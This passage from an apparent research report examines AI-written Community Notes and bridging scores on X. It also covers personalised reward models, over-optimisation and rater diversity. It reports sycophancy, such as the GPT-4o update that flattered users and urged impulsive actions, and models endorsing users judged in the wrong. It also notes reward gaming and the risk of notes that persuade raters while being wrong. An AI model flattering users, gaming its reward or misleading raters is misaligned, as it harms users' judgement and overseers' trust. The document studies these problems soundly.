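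On X, a note effectively needs at least 10 ratings to become public, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). Of the notes still undecided, 54% have fewer than 10 ratings.

### Supernotes

On roughly nine in ten posts for which somebody has proposed a note, no note ever becomes public. Some of the proposals are wrong or unnecessary, but others contain useful facts in a partisan tone, or only part of the relevant context. De, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *Supernotes*, built a system that combines such notes into one with broader appeal. It works in six steps:

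1. GPT-4o mini writes 100 drafts, each based on a different selection or ordering of the existing notes.
2. The system discards drafts that are argumentative, speculative or longer than 280 characters, and those with broken links or links that the existing notes don't contain.
3. It forms a simulated jury by picking raters at random from the Community Notes data.
4. A personalised predictor estimates the probability that each juror would rate a draft helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and the system draws one rating from these probabilities.
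5. Keeping the jurors' intercepts and factors fixed, the system finds the note intercept and note factor that best fit the drawn ratings, by least squares.
6. It selects the draft with the highest intercept.

This is best-of-n selection with a predicted bridging score. The personalised predictor is a ten-layer neural network that takes numerical summaries of the post and the note, along with the rater's intercept and factor. De and colleagues trained it on the earliest 80% of 2.1 million ratings and tested it on the latest 10%, where it reached an AUC of 0.85. This means, roughly, that if one rating belongs to a category and another doesn't, the predictor gives the first a higher probability of belonging 85% of the time.

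The random draw in step 4 prevents the jury from being too positive. If every juror has a 60% chance of rating a draft helpful, always choosing the most likely rating would produce a unanimous jury. With a random draw, about 40% of the jurors don't rate the draft helpful. In tests on existing notes, this reduced the average error in the predicted score from 0.16 to 0.09.

De and colleagues then checked whether the jury could identify the note on a post that real raters had scored highest. The jury picked the correct note 70% of the time, nearly twice the rate expected from guessing. Accuracy was 76% when a post had two notes but only 49% when it had more than three. These notes came from different people and often made different points, so the test is less informative about how well a jury can choose among 100 drafts by the same language model.

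In the main experiment, 42 US participants, half left-leaning and half right-leaning, compared Supernotes with the best existing notes on 100 posts. They preferred the Supernote 75.2% of the time and rated it 0.76 on average, against 0.58 for the existing note. They also judged the Supernotes clearer, better sourced and less argumentative.

De and colleagues included only posts that had no public note yet and for which their own model scored the Supernote above both the best existing note and the 0.4 threshold. The 75.2% therefore applies to posts where the model already predicted success. Even so, when the researchers ran the participants' ratings through the Community Notes algorithm, the Supernotes averaged 0.32, which was above the existing notes' 0.24 but below the threshold. Regularisation may account for some of the shortfall, since only about five participants rated each note. Choosing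 the highest of 100 predictions may also have contributed, because it tends to select drafts whose scores the model has overestimated.

A second experiment tested how much selection contributed. Twenty people compared Supernotes with drafts picked at random from the same generator and preferred the Supernote 61.5% of the time. On the Bradley–Terry scale, this is a gap of 0.47, compared with 1.11 between Supernotes and existing notes. If the two experiments are comparable, selection accounts for about two fifths of the improvement, and the rest comes from having a language model combine the notes.

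Neither experiment compared the bridging score with a simpler rule, such as choosing the draft with the highest average predicted rating. That rule might have worked just as well, especially if most of the drafts were neutral in tone. The results support using a simulated jury to select drafts, but they don't show that the formula for agreement between camps improves the selection.

### Reinforcement learning from community feedback

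Supernotes leaves the language model unchanged. Li, De and colleagues propose training a language model with the same kind of prediction, a method they call reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF). A reward model would predict how different types of users would rate a note, and the reward would be the expected note intercept calculated from these predictions. Training would then shift the language model towards notes that opposed camps should both find helpful. Only people would rate the finished notes, so the community would still decide which ones X displays.

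The researchers warn that such a model could learn to write notes that are persuasive but wrong. Raters judge how helpful a note seems, so training will reward any inaccurate notes that seem helpful. A capable model could also assemble an impressive set of sources for almost any claim, which would make its errors harder for raters to spot. One safeguard the researchers suggest is to show raters arguments from two AI systems, one attacking the note and one defending it.

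Li, De and colleagues also warn that a model trained only to raise this score would settle on a safe, bland style. Suppose a specific note averages 1 from one camp and 0.5 from the other, while a vague one averages 0.8 from both. With a global mean of 0.5, the formula gives the specific note 0.25 and the vague one 0.3, so training would favour the vague note even if readers would learn more from the specific one. They suggest also rewarding notes that are new in style or that approach the subject differently. This might produce more variety, but novel notes can also be wrong.

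They proposed RLCF without training a model. No published study since then appears to have trained a language model on a predicted bridging score. The closest known system is CN Grok, a version of SpaceXAI's Grok that writes notes on X. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, say its additional training was based on Community Notes data and was meant to improve its research, judgement and presentation. This could mean that the reward was a predicted intercept, as in RLCF, or that the model had ordinary training on notes that did well.

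Other projects have trained models on a community's feedback without rewarding agreement between camps. *LLUMI* (2026) used feedback from online peers to train a 7-billion-parameter model that helps people write mental health support. It used supervised fine-tuning, then DPO. Like a pooled reward model, standard DPO can favour a response that one camp loves and another hates. X prohibits developers from using its API or content to train foundation or frontier models, which may discourage outsiders from trying RLCF.

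### Selection for agreement in a live system

CN Grok is part of the Community Writer, the largest AI system that proposes notes on X. CN Grok and the standard Grok 4.20 each write up to three drafts for a post. ClaimOpinion, a small language model trained on earlier ratings to predict whether people will find a note helpful, then picks each model's best draft. Other models reject drafts that seem unlikely to succeed, and another deletes published proposals that get poor early ratings. The Community Writer therefore selects for predicted approval at several stages, whatever reward its developers used in training.

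X puts similar pressure on outside developers, who can publish more notes if they learn to predict agreement. An AI writer must pass a test based on ClaimOpinion's scores before its notes can reach human raters. After that, its daily quota depends on its hit rate, which is its notes rated helpful minus those rated not helpful, divided by all its notes with enough ratings to count. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500.

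In June 2026, the Community Writer produced 52% of the notes that became public while using 22% of all ratings, or nearly four times as many public notes per rating as all other writers combined. But it chooses posts on which a note is likely to succeed and removes notes that start badly, so the figure doesn't measure how well it writes. The team that built the Community Writer also made these measurements.

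### A field test on X

Li and Bakker compare AI and human note writers in more detail. Both had worked on the RLCF proposal, but the system they tested used commercial models with no special training. Grok 4 Fast searched for evidence, and GPT-5 mini decided whether a post needed a note and wrote it. The instructions called for sources from across the political spectrum, and ClaimOpinion screened the results. From November 2025 to January 2026, the system published 1,614 notes, labelled as AI-written. Li and Bakker compared them with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people.

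On average, raters in all three political groups were more likely to call the AI notes helpful:

| Raters | AI notes rated helpful | Human notes rated helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 79.6% | 68.1% |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% |
| Right-leaning | 73.1% | 67.5% |

The AI notes' advantage among right-leaning raters nearly disappears in an analysis of individual ratings that allows for differences between raters and notes. On the scale from 0 to 1, the AI notes' lead was 0.098 among neutral raters, 0.095 on the left and 0.012 on the right. A version of the analysis that uses each rater's exact factor implies that the lead falls to zero at about 0.55 on the right, and that raters further to the right favor human notes.

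The AI notes' lead was also small when the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post. Raters gave both notes the same rating in 71% of these comparisons and rated the AI note higher in 54.4% of the rest.

Although raters liked the AI notes more, a smaller share of them became public: 13.1%, compared with 18.0% of the human notes. The AI notes were also less likely to receive a verdict of "not helpful" (1.1%, compared with 4.1%), and most of them stayed undecided.

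Timing makes these figures hard to interpret. People could write a note as soon as they saw a post, but X offered the post to AI writers only after enough users had flagged it. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. The median human note collected 51 ratings and the median AI note 22, so regularisation held down the AI notes' scores more. Li and Bakker tried to correct for this in several ways:

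| Notes compared | AI notes that became public | Human notes that became public |
|---|---|---|
| All | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| At least 10 ratings | 18.7% | 20.9% |
| At least 30 ratings | 27.9% | 27.0% |
| Written within an hour of each other on the same post | 21.6% | 22.8% |

The gap is statistically significant in the first two rows but not in the others. The last comparison addresses timing most directly, but it includes only 190 AI notes and has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Li and Bakker also recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then scored slightly higher on average than the human notes (0.21 compared with 0.18), but the two groups did not differ significantly in how many would have become public. Timing therefore seems to explain most of the AI notes' deficit, but there is little evidence that they would become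 public more often than human notes with equal exposure.

Raters were more likely to say that the AI notes cited good sources and less likely to call them argumentative. But they said the note wasn't needed in 36.6% of unfavourable ratings of AI notes, compared with 25.7% for human notes. The system sometimes took jokes and opinions literally and corrected them.

### Collaborative Notes

In February 2026, X introduced Collaborative Notes, in which Grok drafts a note after an experienced contributor flags a post. Contributors rate the draft and can suggest changes in their own words, and Grok uses this feedback to write new versions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) studied all 19,146 versions written for 10,600 posts in the first three months.

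The most common type of suggestion, about 40% of the total, disputed a factual claim. Grok's adoption rates were highest for criticisms of sources (38%) and edits to the wording or format (31%). It adopted only 1% of suggestions that expressed a moral or personal judgement and 4% of those that objected to the use of AI. This may keep opinion out of the notes, but it also means people have almost no influence over the values behind them through written feedback.

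The final versions had higher bridging scores than the first ones, and notes with more revisions improved more. Part of this improvement may be regression to the mean. X more readily replaces versions that raters have judged unhelpful, so the replaced versions include some that scored low by bad luck. Their successors would tend to score higher even if the revision changed nothing important. Versions with lower scores improved most, which both real improvement and regression to the mean would produce.

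Despite the revisions, only 1.8% of the collaborative notes became public, compared with 14.1% of ordinary AI notes and 9.0% of human notes. Even if the 1.8% counts every version as a separate note, that can't explain the gap, because posts averaged fewer than two versions each.

A shortage of ratings is a more likely explanation. The median collaborative note had five raters across all its versions, while the median human note had 23. Each new version also starts without ratings, and only 41% of the people who rated a first version came back to rate the second. Revision may therefore improve the text but lose the ratings that show broad support. The raters who took part were more politically polarised than usual, and suggestions from people with extreme factors led to smaller improvements.

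Of the posts, 76.5% had no human or ordinary AI note, so they may also have been harder to write notes for or less prominent. The low success rate therefore doesn't show that collaboration makes notes worse. De, Slaughter and colleagues suggest carrying ratings over from one version of a note to the next, using people who rated both to estimate how other raters' opinions would have changed.

### What agreement leaves out

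A bridging score measures whether opposed camps accept a note, not whether the note is true. Suppose a note correctly reports the result of an election, and one camp rates it 1 while the other rates it 0.2. With a global mean of 0.5, its score is 0.1, so X won't show it. If both camps believe the same falsehood, a note that repeats it can score high enough to be shown.

In practice, the notes may be fairly accurate. Miller and colleagues cite a study by Allen and colleagues in which 97% of the notes examined on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. But this figure doesn't measure how often one camp blocks a correct note. De, Slaughter and colleagues cite a finding by Wack and colleagues that notes tend to appear on topics that are easier to fact-check.

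AI writers could strengthen this tendency. The Community Writer decides which posts to work on first using a model trained to predict whether a post will get a public note. If one camp regularly rejects accurate notes on a subject, the model can learn to give that subject a low priority. Raters would then never see a draft they could have accepted.

The score can also miss disagreements that don't follow the main political division. Suppose 90% of the raters in each political camp are under 60 and rate a note 1, while the other 10% are older and rate it 0. Both camps average 0.9, so the note's score is 0.4 and it can become public. In the first example, 90% of raters also favoured the note, but its score was zero because the 10% who rejected it formed the opposing political camp. The algorithm protects a minority in this way only if its members have similar positions on the scale it has learned.

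A single factor also poorly captures differences between moderates and extremists, because it assumes that a note's appeal changes steadily across the scale. Li and Bakker's results suggest that appeal can instead be highest near the centre. Their model predicts an average rating for AI notes of 0.89 from a rater in the centre, 0.74 from one with a factor of −0.8 and 0.57 from one with a factor of +0.8. A straight line can't capture this fall at both ends, though it can capture the difference between left and right. If most raters are moderate, a note can earn a high score largely from their approval, even though people at both ends like it much less.

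The formula can include more than one factor. In the age example, adding a second factor separating older from younger raters would reduce the note's score from 0.4 to zero. Each additional factor gives the algorithm another way to attribute approval to one group's taste, so fewer notes would pass. Somebody would have to decide which divisions matter enough to block a note.

A simulated jury can only represent divisions that its predictor has information about. The Supernotes predictor represents each juror only by how generous their ratings are and where they stand on the main scale. Two jurors who match on both get the same predicted probabilities, whatever their age, country or religion. A larger jury would give a steadier estimate of agreement across that scale, but it wouldn't show whether older people in both camps object.

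## What happens when a system is optimised against these predictions

Supernotes and the Community Writer use their predictions to pick among finished drafts. A developer with a personalised predictor can do the same, apply the predictor to every word as the model writes, or train a policy on it. These uses differ in how much computation they need and in how far they push a system towards the predictor's mistakes.

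### Four ways to use a personal reward

The most direct way to use these predictions is to train a separate policy for each person. Generating an answer then takes the usual amount of compute, but every user needs a training run, and another if their tastes change. To save money, developers can keep the language model's weights fixed and train a small set of extra parameters for each user. With 20 million extra parameters at two bytes each, one user needs 40 megabytes of storage and a million users need 40 terabytes. A large company can afford that much storage, so the million training runs are the bigger obstacle.

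Poddar and colleagues instead train one policy for all users and give it a user vector as an extra input. During training, the system draws vectors at random from the prior, and the policy learns to achieve a high reward under each of them. For a new user, the encoder turns a few choices into a vector, and the policy adapts without further training.

To keep one user's rewards from being much larger than another's, Poddar and colleagues train the policy on the average probability that the user would prefer the response to others in the data. This average, the user's own Borda count, always lies between 0 and 1, but it understates strong preferences.

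The tests used simulated tasks, such as steering to a user's favourite spot in a maze. The conditioned policy succeeded more often than policies trained on a pooled reward. Those policies headed for the wrong goal or picked one at random. When the system chose the most informative questions to ask a new user, it needed half as many questions to reach the same performance. The language experiments tested the predictor but not a policy.

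Reward-guided decoding changes how the model picks each token. *Personalized LLM Decoding via Contrasting Personal Preference* (2025) compares a base model with a version fine-tuned for the user, and gives each candidate token the reward

ln [π_user(token | text so far) / π_base(token | text so far)].

As in DPO, a rise in probability serves as the reward. If the user's model gives a token a probability of 0.3 and the base model gives it 0.1, the token's reward is 1.10. A token with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.45 gets 0.11, so the method picks the first token, although the second is more probable under both models. The method considers only a shortlist of tokens. Without the shortlist, a token whose probability had risen from one in a million to one in ten thousand would get a higher reward than either.

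That method still requires a fine-tuned model for each user. *On-the-fly Preference Alignment via Principle-Guided Decoding* (2025) avoids this by comparing one model's predictions with and without a written principle to follow. Every token then takes two passes through the model, which roughly doubles the time to write an answer.

Best-of-n selection needs no change to the language model. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) measured how much users would gain from an oracle, an ideal selector that always picks the candidate that suits them best. Ordinary language models already wrote well-personalised candidates, but general reward models recovered only a small fraction of the oracle's gain. But an oracle can set an unrealistic target. If a judge's scores for equally good answers have a standard deviation of 0.1, the best of 16 will score about 0.18 above average by chance, and no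 reward model could recover that gain.

Best-of-n takes a lot of compute because the model must generate n answers and a reward model must score each one. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* reduces the compute needed for scoring by using a ranker with about a million parameters. Across nine datasets, this ranker recovered most of the gain from fine-tuned reward models with billions of parameters. It also matched personalised reward models without using preference labels from each user.

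| Use of the reward | Cost for each new user | Cost for each answer |
|---|---|---|
| One policy per person | A training run and stored parameters | One ordinary answer |
| One policy with a user vector | A few choices to infer the vector | One ordinary answer |
| Reward-guided decoding | A fitted reward, a fine-tuned model or a written principle | Extra computation for every token |
| Best-of-n selection | A fitted reward or a user profile | n answers and n scores |

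No published experiment seems to compare all four on the same users. *Persona-judge* (2025) describes the choice as a trade-off between resource-intensive training and complex inference, so the method that needs the least compute depends partly on how much each person uses the system. If a personal training run takes as much compute as writing 10,000 answers, and best-of-16 adds 15 answers to every request, training uses less compute overall after about 670 requests. A heavy user might make that many requests within months, but an occasional user never would.

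### Over-optimisation

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a 2023 study in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton optimised against an imperfect reward model and judged the results with a stronger one. With enough optimisation, the stronger model's score fell. This is over-optimisation, which means continuing to raise a predicted score after the quality it stands for has stopped improving.

A predictor can cause over-optimisation even if it passes every test. For example, a user's ideal answer might be 150 words long, but she may have only compared answers of 50 to 150 words. She always picks the longer one, so a linear predictor learns that longer is better, and it will be right about every new pair in that range. Best-of-16 might then give her 250 words, if the model sometimes writes that much. A policy trained hard against the same predictor could write thousands of words.

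Best-of-n changes the model's output less than reinforcement learning can, because it makes any response at most n times as likely. With n at 16, a one-in-a-million response appears at most 16 times in a million. Reinforcement learning has no such limit. The KL penalty discourages large changes, but if its weight β is low and the predicted reward is high enough, the same response can become common.

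*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) shows the problem using real user feedback. The researchers trained a chatbot partly on a reward based on users' "Love" reactions, which often went to messages that ended with an affectionate goodbye. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% with a moderate weight on this reward, and to 2.8% with an aggressive one. Only the aggressive version began to repeat "bye" within a response. Trying several weights effectively limited the problem. The reward seems to have been pooled across users, so the same fault appeared in many users' conversations and was easy to spot.

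### Rewards fitted to a handful of choices

Errors may do more damage when a reward comes from a few choices by one person. A simple case can show why. Say the user's reward is a weighted sum of features with true weights w, and the predictor has fitted weights ŵ. In the starting model's responses, the features vary independently, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the policy moves a KL divergence of K from the starting model in the direction that ŵ favours, the user's true average reward changes by

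√(2K) · |w| · cos(w, ŵ).

Here |w| is the length of the weight vector, and cos is the cosine similarity. The cosine is the share of the possible improvement that the user receives. If it is negative, every further step of optimisation makes the answers worse for her.

With ten features, ten choices between typical responses and |w| equal to 1, the standard formula for logistic regression gives each fitted weight an error of at least 0.45. If the true weights are all the same size, each is 0.32. The cosine between the fitted and true weights is then about 0.58, and about a quarter of the fitted weights have the wrong sign. For those features, training pushes the answers in the direction the user dislikes. The formula assumes plenty of data, so the result with ten choices could be worse. With 1,000 choices, the cosine would be about 0.99.

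A pooled model has far less noise than one trained only on a single person's ten choices, but it has the crowd's weights instead of hers. If the cosine between the two sets of weights is 0.7, she is still better off with the pooled policy. Starting from the crowd's weights and adjusting them as she makes choices could beat both. PAL does something similar, starting each new person at the average of the people already fitted.

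Shared features also limit the damage. If a user has only ten weights of her own, her choices can change how much each measured quality counts, but they can't create a reward for something no feature detects. However, a personal weight can magnify a flaw in a shared feature. Suppose a feature meant to detect warmth also responds to repeated goodbyes. If the crowd's weight on it is 0.1 and one user's is 2, her policy gets 20 times as much reward for saying goodbye again.

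Such a fault would also be harder to find, because it might appear in only one person's conversations. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends checking a trained system against human judgements not used in training. A developer can do this for one policy but can't hire raters to check a million, and a user who has made ten choices has few to set aside for testing.

No one seems to have published a measurement of how quickly over-optimisation sets in with a predictor fitted to one person's choices, and the available evidence is indirect. *On-the-fly Preference Alignment via Principle-Guided Decoding* found that personalised principles shifted a model's predictions more than general ones did. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026), a paper on image generation, proposes that reward models that predict human preferences less accurately are easier to exploit. If this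 also applies to text, a personal predictor with 57% accuracy is a poor target for hard optimisation. High accuracy isn't enough either, since in Kalra and colleagues' simulated kitchen, two predictors were almost equally accurate but one led to a far more successful policy.

### Sycophancy and the GPT-4o update

More data can correct errors in predicted approval, but it can't help when approval is the wrong target. If people like to hear that they are right, an accurate predictor of their approval will reward a chatbot for telling them so. This can encourage sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them too much. Fortune (2026) cites a 2024 Anthropic paper that attributes it partly to human judgements that favour sycophantic responses.

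OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift. The company called this an early assessment, and changes to memory and the freshness of the data, among others, may also have contributed.

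A small change in the signal weights can have a large effect on behaviour. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 1 point above an agreeable one, while the thumbs signal scores the agreeable answer 1.5 points higher. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the frank answer leads by 0.25. With weights of 0.55 and 0.45, it trails by 0.125. If the starting model writes both equally often and β is 0.1, the best policy's share of frank answers falls from 92% to 22%.

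OpenAI's tests before release didn't prevent this. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. The company had no deployment test for sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well. Asking more users whether they liked the answers would have helped little, because the training had already made the answers more likeable.

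OpenAI doesn't describe the thumbs signal as a personalised reward, so the episode shows what can go wrong with user approval in general. Personalisation could reduce sycophancy or increase it. If 55% of users prefer a flattering answer and 45% a frank one, a model optimised hard against a pooled reward will flatter everybody, while a personalised reward can let the 45% get frank answers. But a personalised reward could also learn which people respond most to flattery, and on which subjects. OpenAI had seen cases where ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. In KIOS's *AI's a suck up*, the computer scientist Ishtiaque Ahmed compares the technology to social media, which also keeps people engaged by learning what appeals to each of them.

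### How sycophantic advice affects people

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often 11 language models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. The models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral, affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

| Type of message | Number | Human responses that endorsed the action | AI responses that endorsed it |
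|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | 39% | About 87% |
| Reddit posts whose writer the community judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Statements about harmful, deceptive or illegal actions | 6,560 | No baseline given | 47% |

The 87% figure is based on reading the models' "48% higher" rate as 48 percentage points higher, which fits how the researchers label their chart. The second row has a zero because of how they chose the posts. The rates also leave out replies that neither endorsed nor rejected the action. For the median model, this left 1,432 replies to the 6,560 statements about harmful actions, so it would be wrong to say that the models endorsed nearly half of all those actions. Even so, the models often sided with users whom other people had judged to be in the wrong.

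Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from Reddit and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or criticised it. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot for eight turns. Afterwards they rated how strongly they felt they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour.

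| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right, after sycophantic replies | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The 10% fall in the live chat was about half a point on a seven-point scale. Neither the tone nor the label significantly changed these effects, so telling users that advice comes from an AI system may not protect them. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict. After sycophantic replies, 50% of the letters apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% after critical replies.

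The experiments had no neutral condition, so part of the gap could come from critical replies making people more willing to apologise. The ratings also measured people's intentions straight after a single exchange, not their later behaviour.

Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9–15% higher for quality and were 13% more likely to say they would use the adviser again. A preference model trained on these ratings would learn to reward the replies that made people less willing to apologise. OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April 2025) and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. This may help if people come to regret bad advice. But if the company judged satisfaction by whether users return, sycophantic answers could still score well.

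*Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026) reports an exchange about the study in *Science*. Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University objected that highly rated online comments and expert responses may not reflect how people behave in ordinary relationships, where they also flatter each other. Meng also warned that less sycophantic systems might seem less empathetic and be less pleasant to use. Cheng and colleagues replied that their baseline was the judgement of outsiders with no stake in the conflict, and that the results held when they used paid online workers instead of Reddit users. They accepted that no single baseline is perfect, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and an assistant.

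Meng's objection affects how sycophantic the models appear compared with people, but not the experiments, which compared two kinds of AI-written reply. The chatbot's effect would not be harmless just because a friend's flattery also made people less willing to apologise.

### A floor under personal rewards

These results support limiting what a personal reward can change. One proposal is to apply the same minimum standards of safety and accuracy to all users. A user's choices could then determine the length, tone and emphasis of an answer about medication, but not the maximum dose it gives.

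If developers build the floor by adding a safety score to the personal reward, a large enough personal reward can outweigh it. For example, if a response loses 5 points for breaking a safety rule but its predicted personal reward is 6 points higher than that of any safe response, the system will still choose it. A constraint instead removes the response before the personal reward applies. With best-of-n, the system can discard candidates that fail the shared checks and rank the rest by the user's taste. The GPT-4o update shows the risk of relying on weights, since OpenAI's safeguard against sycophancy was a reward signal that other changes could weaken.

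A constraint depends on the accuracy of the model that checks it, and strong optimisation can exploit that model's errors too. Checks that are too strict also make personalisation less useful. For example, a nurse and a frightened teenager may need different details about an overdose, so applying the same minimum standard to both could fail one of them.

Checks on facts and safety would also miss much of the sycophancy that Cheng and colleagues studied. "You did what's right for you" contains no claim a fact-checker could test, and an answer can take the user's side in a quarrel without breaking any safety rule. A floor would have to include some standard for good personal advice, and people disagree about that far more than about doses.

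Somebody must then set the standard. OpenAI does this for ChatGPT through its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. After the GPT-4o episode, it promised users more control over ChatGPT where this is "safe and feasible", which leaves the company to decide what qualifies. It also said it was exploring how to use broader, democratic feedback to set default behaviour. Cheng and colleagues suggest that regulators could require companies to test models for sycophancy before release, because companies have little commercial reason to reduce it. But a regulator would also have to decide when support becomes sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their baseline may reflect the norms of a particular online community, and that their participants probably reflect American norms.

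This is a strong objection to calling a floor neutral, but not to having one. A system without a floor also reflects somebody's decision that whatever a user approves of is good enough. The disagreement is easier to manage if the floor covers what an answer must include instead of which side it must take. In an exploratory analysis, Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's perspective. Requiring advice about a conflict to include that perspective would leave the verdict to the user, though it would take another experiment to show whether this makes people more willing to apologise.

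## Whose preferences the trained model represents

A system's behavior depends partly on the raters, the people who decide what the raters see, and whoever sets the floor. It also depends on the base model, the pretrained language model from which developers build both the reward model and the policy. Choosing raters carefully therefore doesn't guarantee that the finished system reflects their preferences, let alone those of a wider public.

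### Who rates

Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset contains 169,352 comparisons from only 115 people, an average of almost 1,500 each. Two later projects recruited far more widely.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* through an online platform for paid studies. One sample matched UK census figures for age, gender and ethnicity, and another matched US figures. For the rest of the world, they set quotas to recruit a similar number of people from each region.

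Participants answered a survey about their background, their values and how they thought an AI system should behave. They then had about six conversations with chatbots: two about anything, two about something important to them, and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four of 21 language models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The conversation continued with the highest-rated model. This produced 68,371 rated responses, or about 46 per person.

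Survey participants disagreed about how important it is for a model to reflect their own values, and no choice of raters can settle that disagreement. When Kirk and colleagues asked them to rate its importance out of 100, the average was 54 and the standard deviation was 26. Nearly everyone wanted factual, fluent and helpful answers, which received average importance scores of 86 to 89.

Meta's Community Alignment dataset covers fewer countries but has more data from each person. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) reports choices collected from 3,603 paid annotators in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who worked in English, French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi. A subset of 2,215 people is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. In the table below, a comparison is one choice from a set of two to four responses.

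| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Median comparisons per rater | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |
| Links each choice to a rater | No | Yes | Yes |

The shared prompts let researchers measure how people disagree on the same question, and the larger number of choices per person helps them fit personalised predictors. In 44% of comparisons the annotators also explained their choice, which could show whether someone liked an answer for its brevity or its content.

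Neither dataset is representative of the world's population. Kirk and colleagues say that PRISM still skews towards White, Western and educated people, partly because of its large UK and US samples. Its 1,500 participants average 20 per country of birth, and a percentage based on 20 people has a margin of error of up to 22 points. Community Alignment has hundreds of participants in each country it covers, but none of them were recruited in Africa or East Asia.

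### What raters are shown

Raters can reveal a preference only if the responses they compare differ in that respect. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If a model writes a religious answer 2% of the time, a set of four independently generated answers will contain both kinds only about 8% of the time. In the remaining cases, all four answers are almost always secular, so a devout rater's choice reveals nothing about this preference.

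To find out how often this happens, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the same five countries. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as for travel advice, and picked one of four answers to each. One was the ordinary answer from a Llama model. The researchers chose the other three to differ in values, usually along one of two dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One dimension runs from traditional and religious values to secular-rational ones, and the other from valuing economic and physical security ("survival") to valuing personal autonomy ("self-expression").

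People's choices varied widely in every country, with the largest number near the middle. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same requests and used GPT-4o to classify the answers. In English, almost all the models' average scores were on the secular-rational and self-expression side, a range that covered only 41% of the people surveyed. The models leaned less strongly that way in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some moved towards traditional and survival values.

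The 41% figure may exaggerate the mismatch, because the main analysis leaves out every case in which someone picked the ordinary Llama answer. It therefore excludes many of the choices that show satisfaction with what models already write. But a more direct measure also shows a lack of variety. Averaged across models, only 15% of sets of four answers contained one with traditional values, and 30% contained one with survival values.

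The remedy is negatively correlated sampling, in which writing one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. Zhang and colleagues do this by asking a model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values". This raised the two figures to 60% and 53%, even though the request doesn't name specific values. They used this method to generate the answers in Community Alignment.

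They also tested whether the extra variety helps a model learn. They had GPT-4o act as a rater who always prefers one kind of value, then trained Llama models on its choices. Models trained on ordinary candidate responses, including PRISM's original responses from 21 models, expressed the chosen value little more than the untrained ones did. Models trained on varied candidates from a single model won about 70–90% of comparisons with the untrained versions. Because the same AI judge labelled the training data and scored the results, the test isolates the effect of the candidates, but it doesn't show how well the method would work with real raters, who have mixed tastes and contradict themselves.

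Varied candidates don't make the data neutral. If a model offers religious and secular answers that are all the same length, the comparisons still won't reveal preferences about length. Shirali and colleagues showed that the mix of responses can also change a pooled model's ranking. In the worst cases that Gölz and colleagues found for standard RLHF, the comparisons are full of responses that the starting model almost never writes. Deliberately varying the candidates could move the data in that direction. Varying them makes disagreement visible, but developers still need a sound way to combine the preferences.

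### What the base model already favours

A reward model starts with whatever its base model learned from pretraining. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested whether preference data removes this influence. They had reward models score every entry in their vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In earlier work, two reward models from the same developer had been trained on the same preference data, but the one built on Google's Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest, and the one built on Meta's Llama scored "Freedom" highest.

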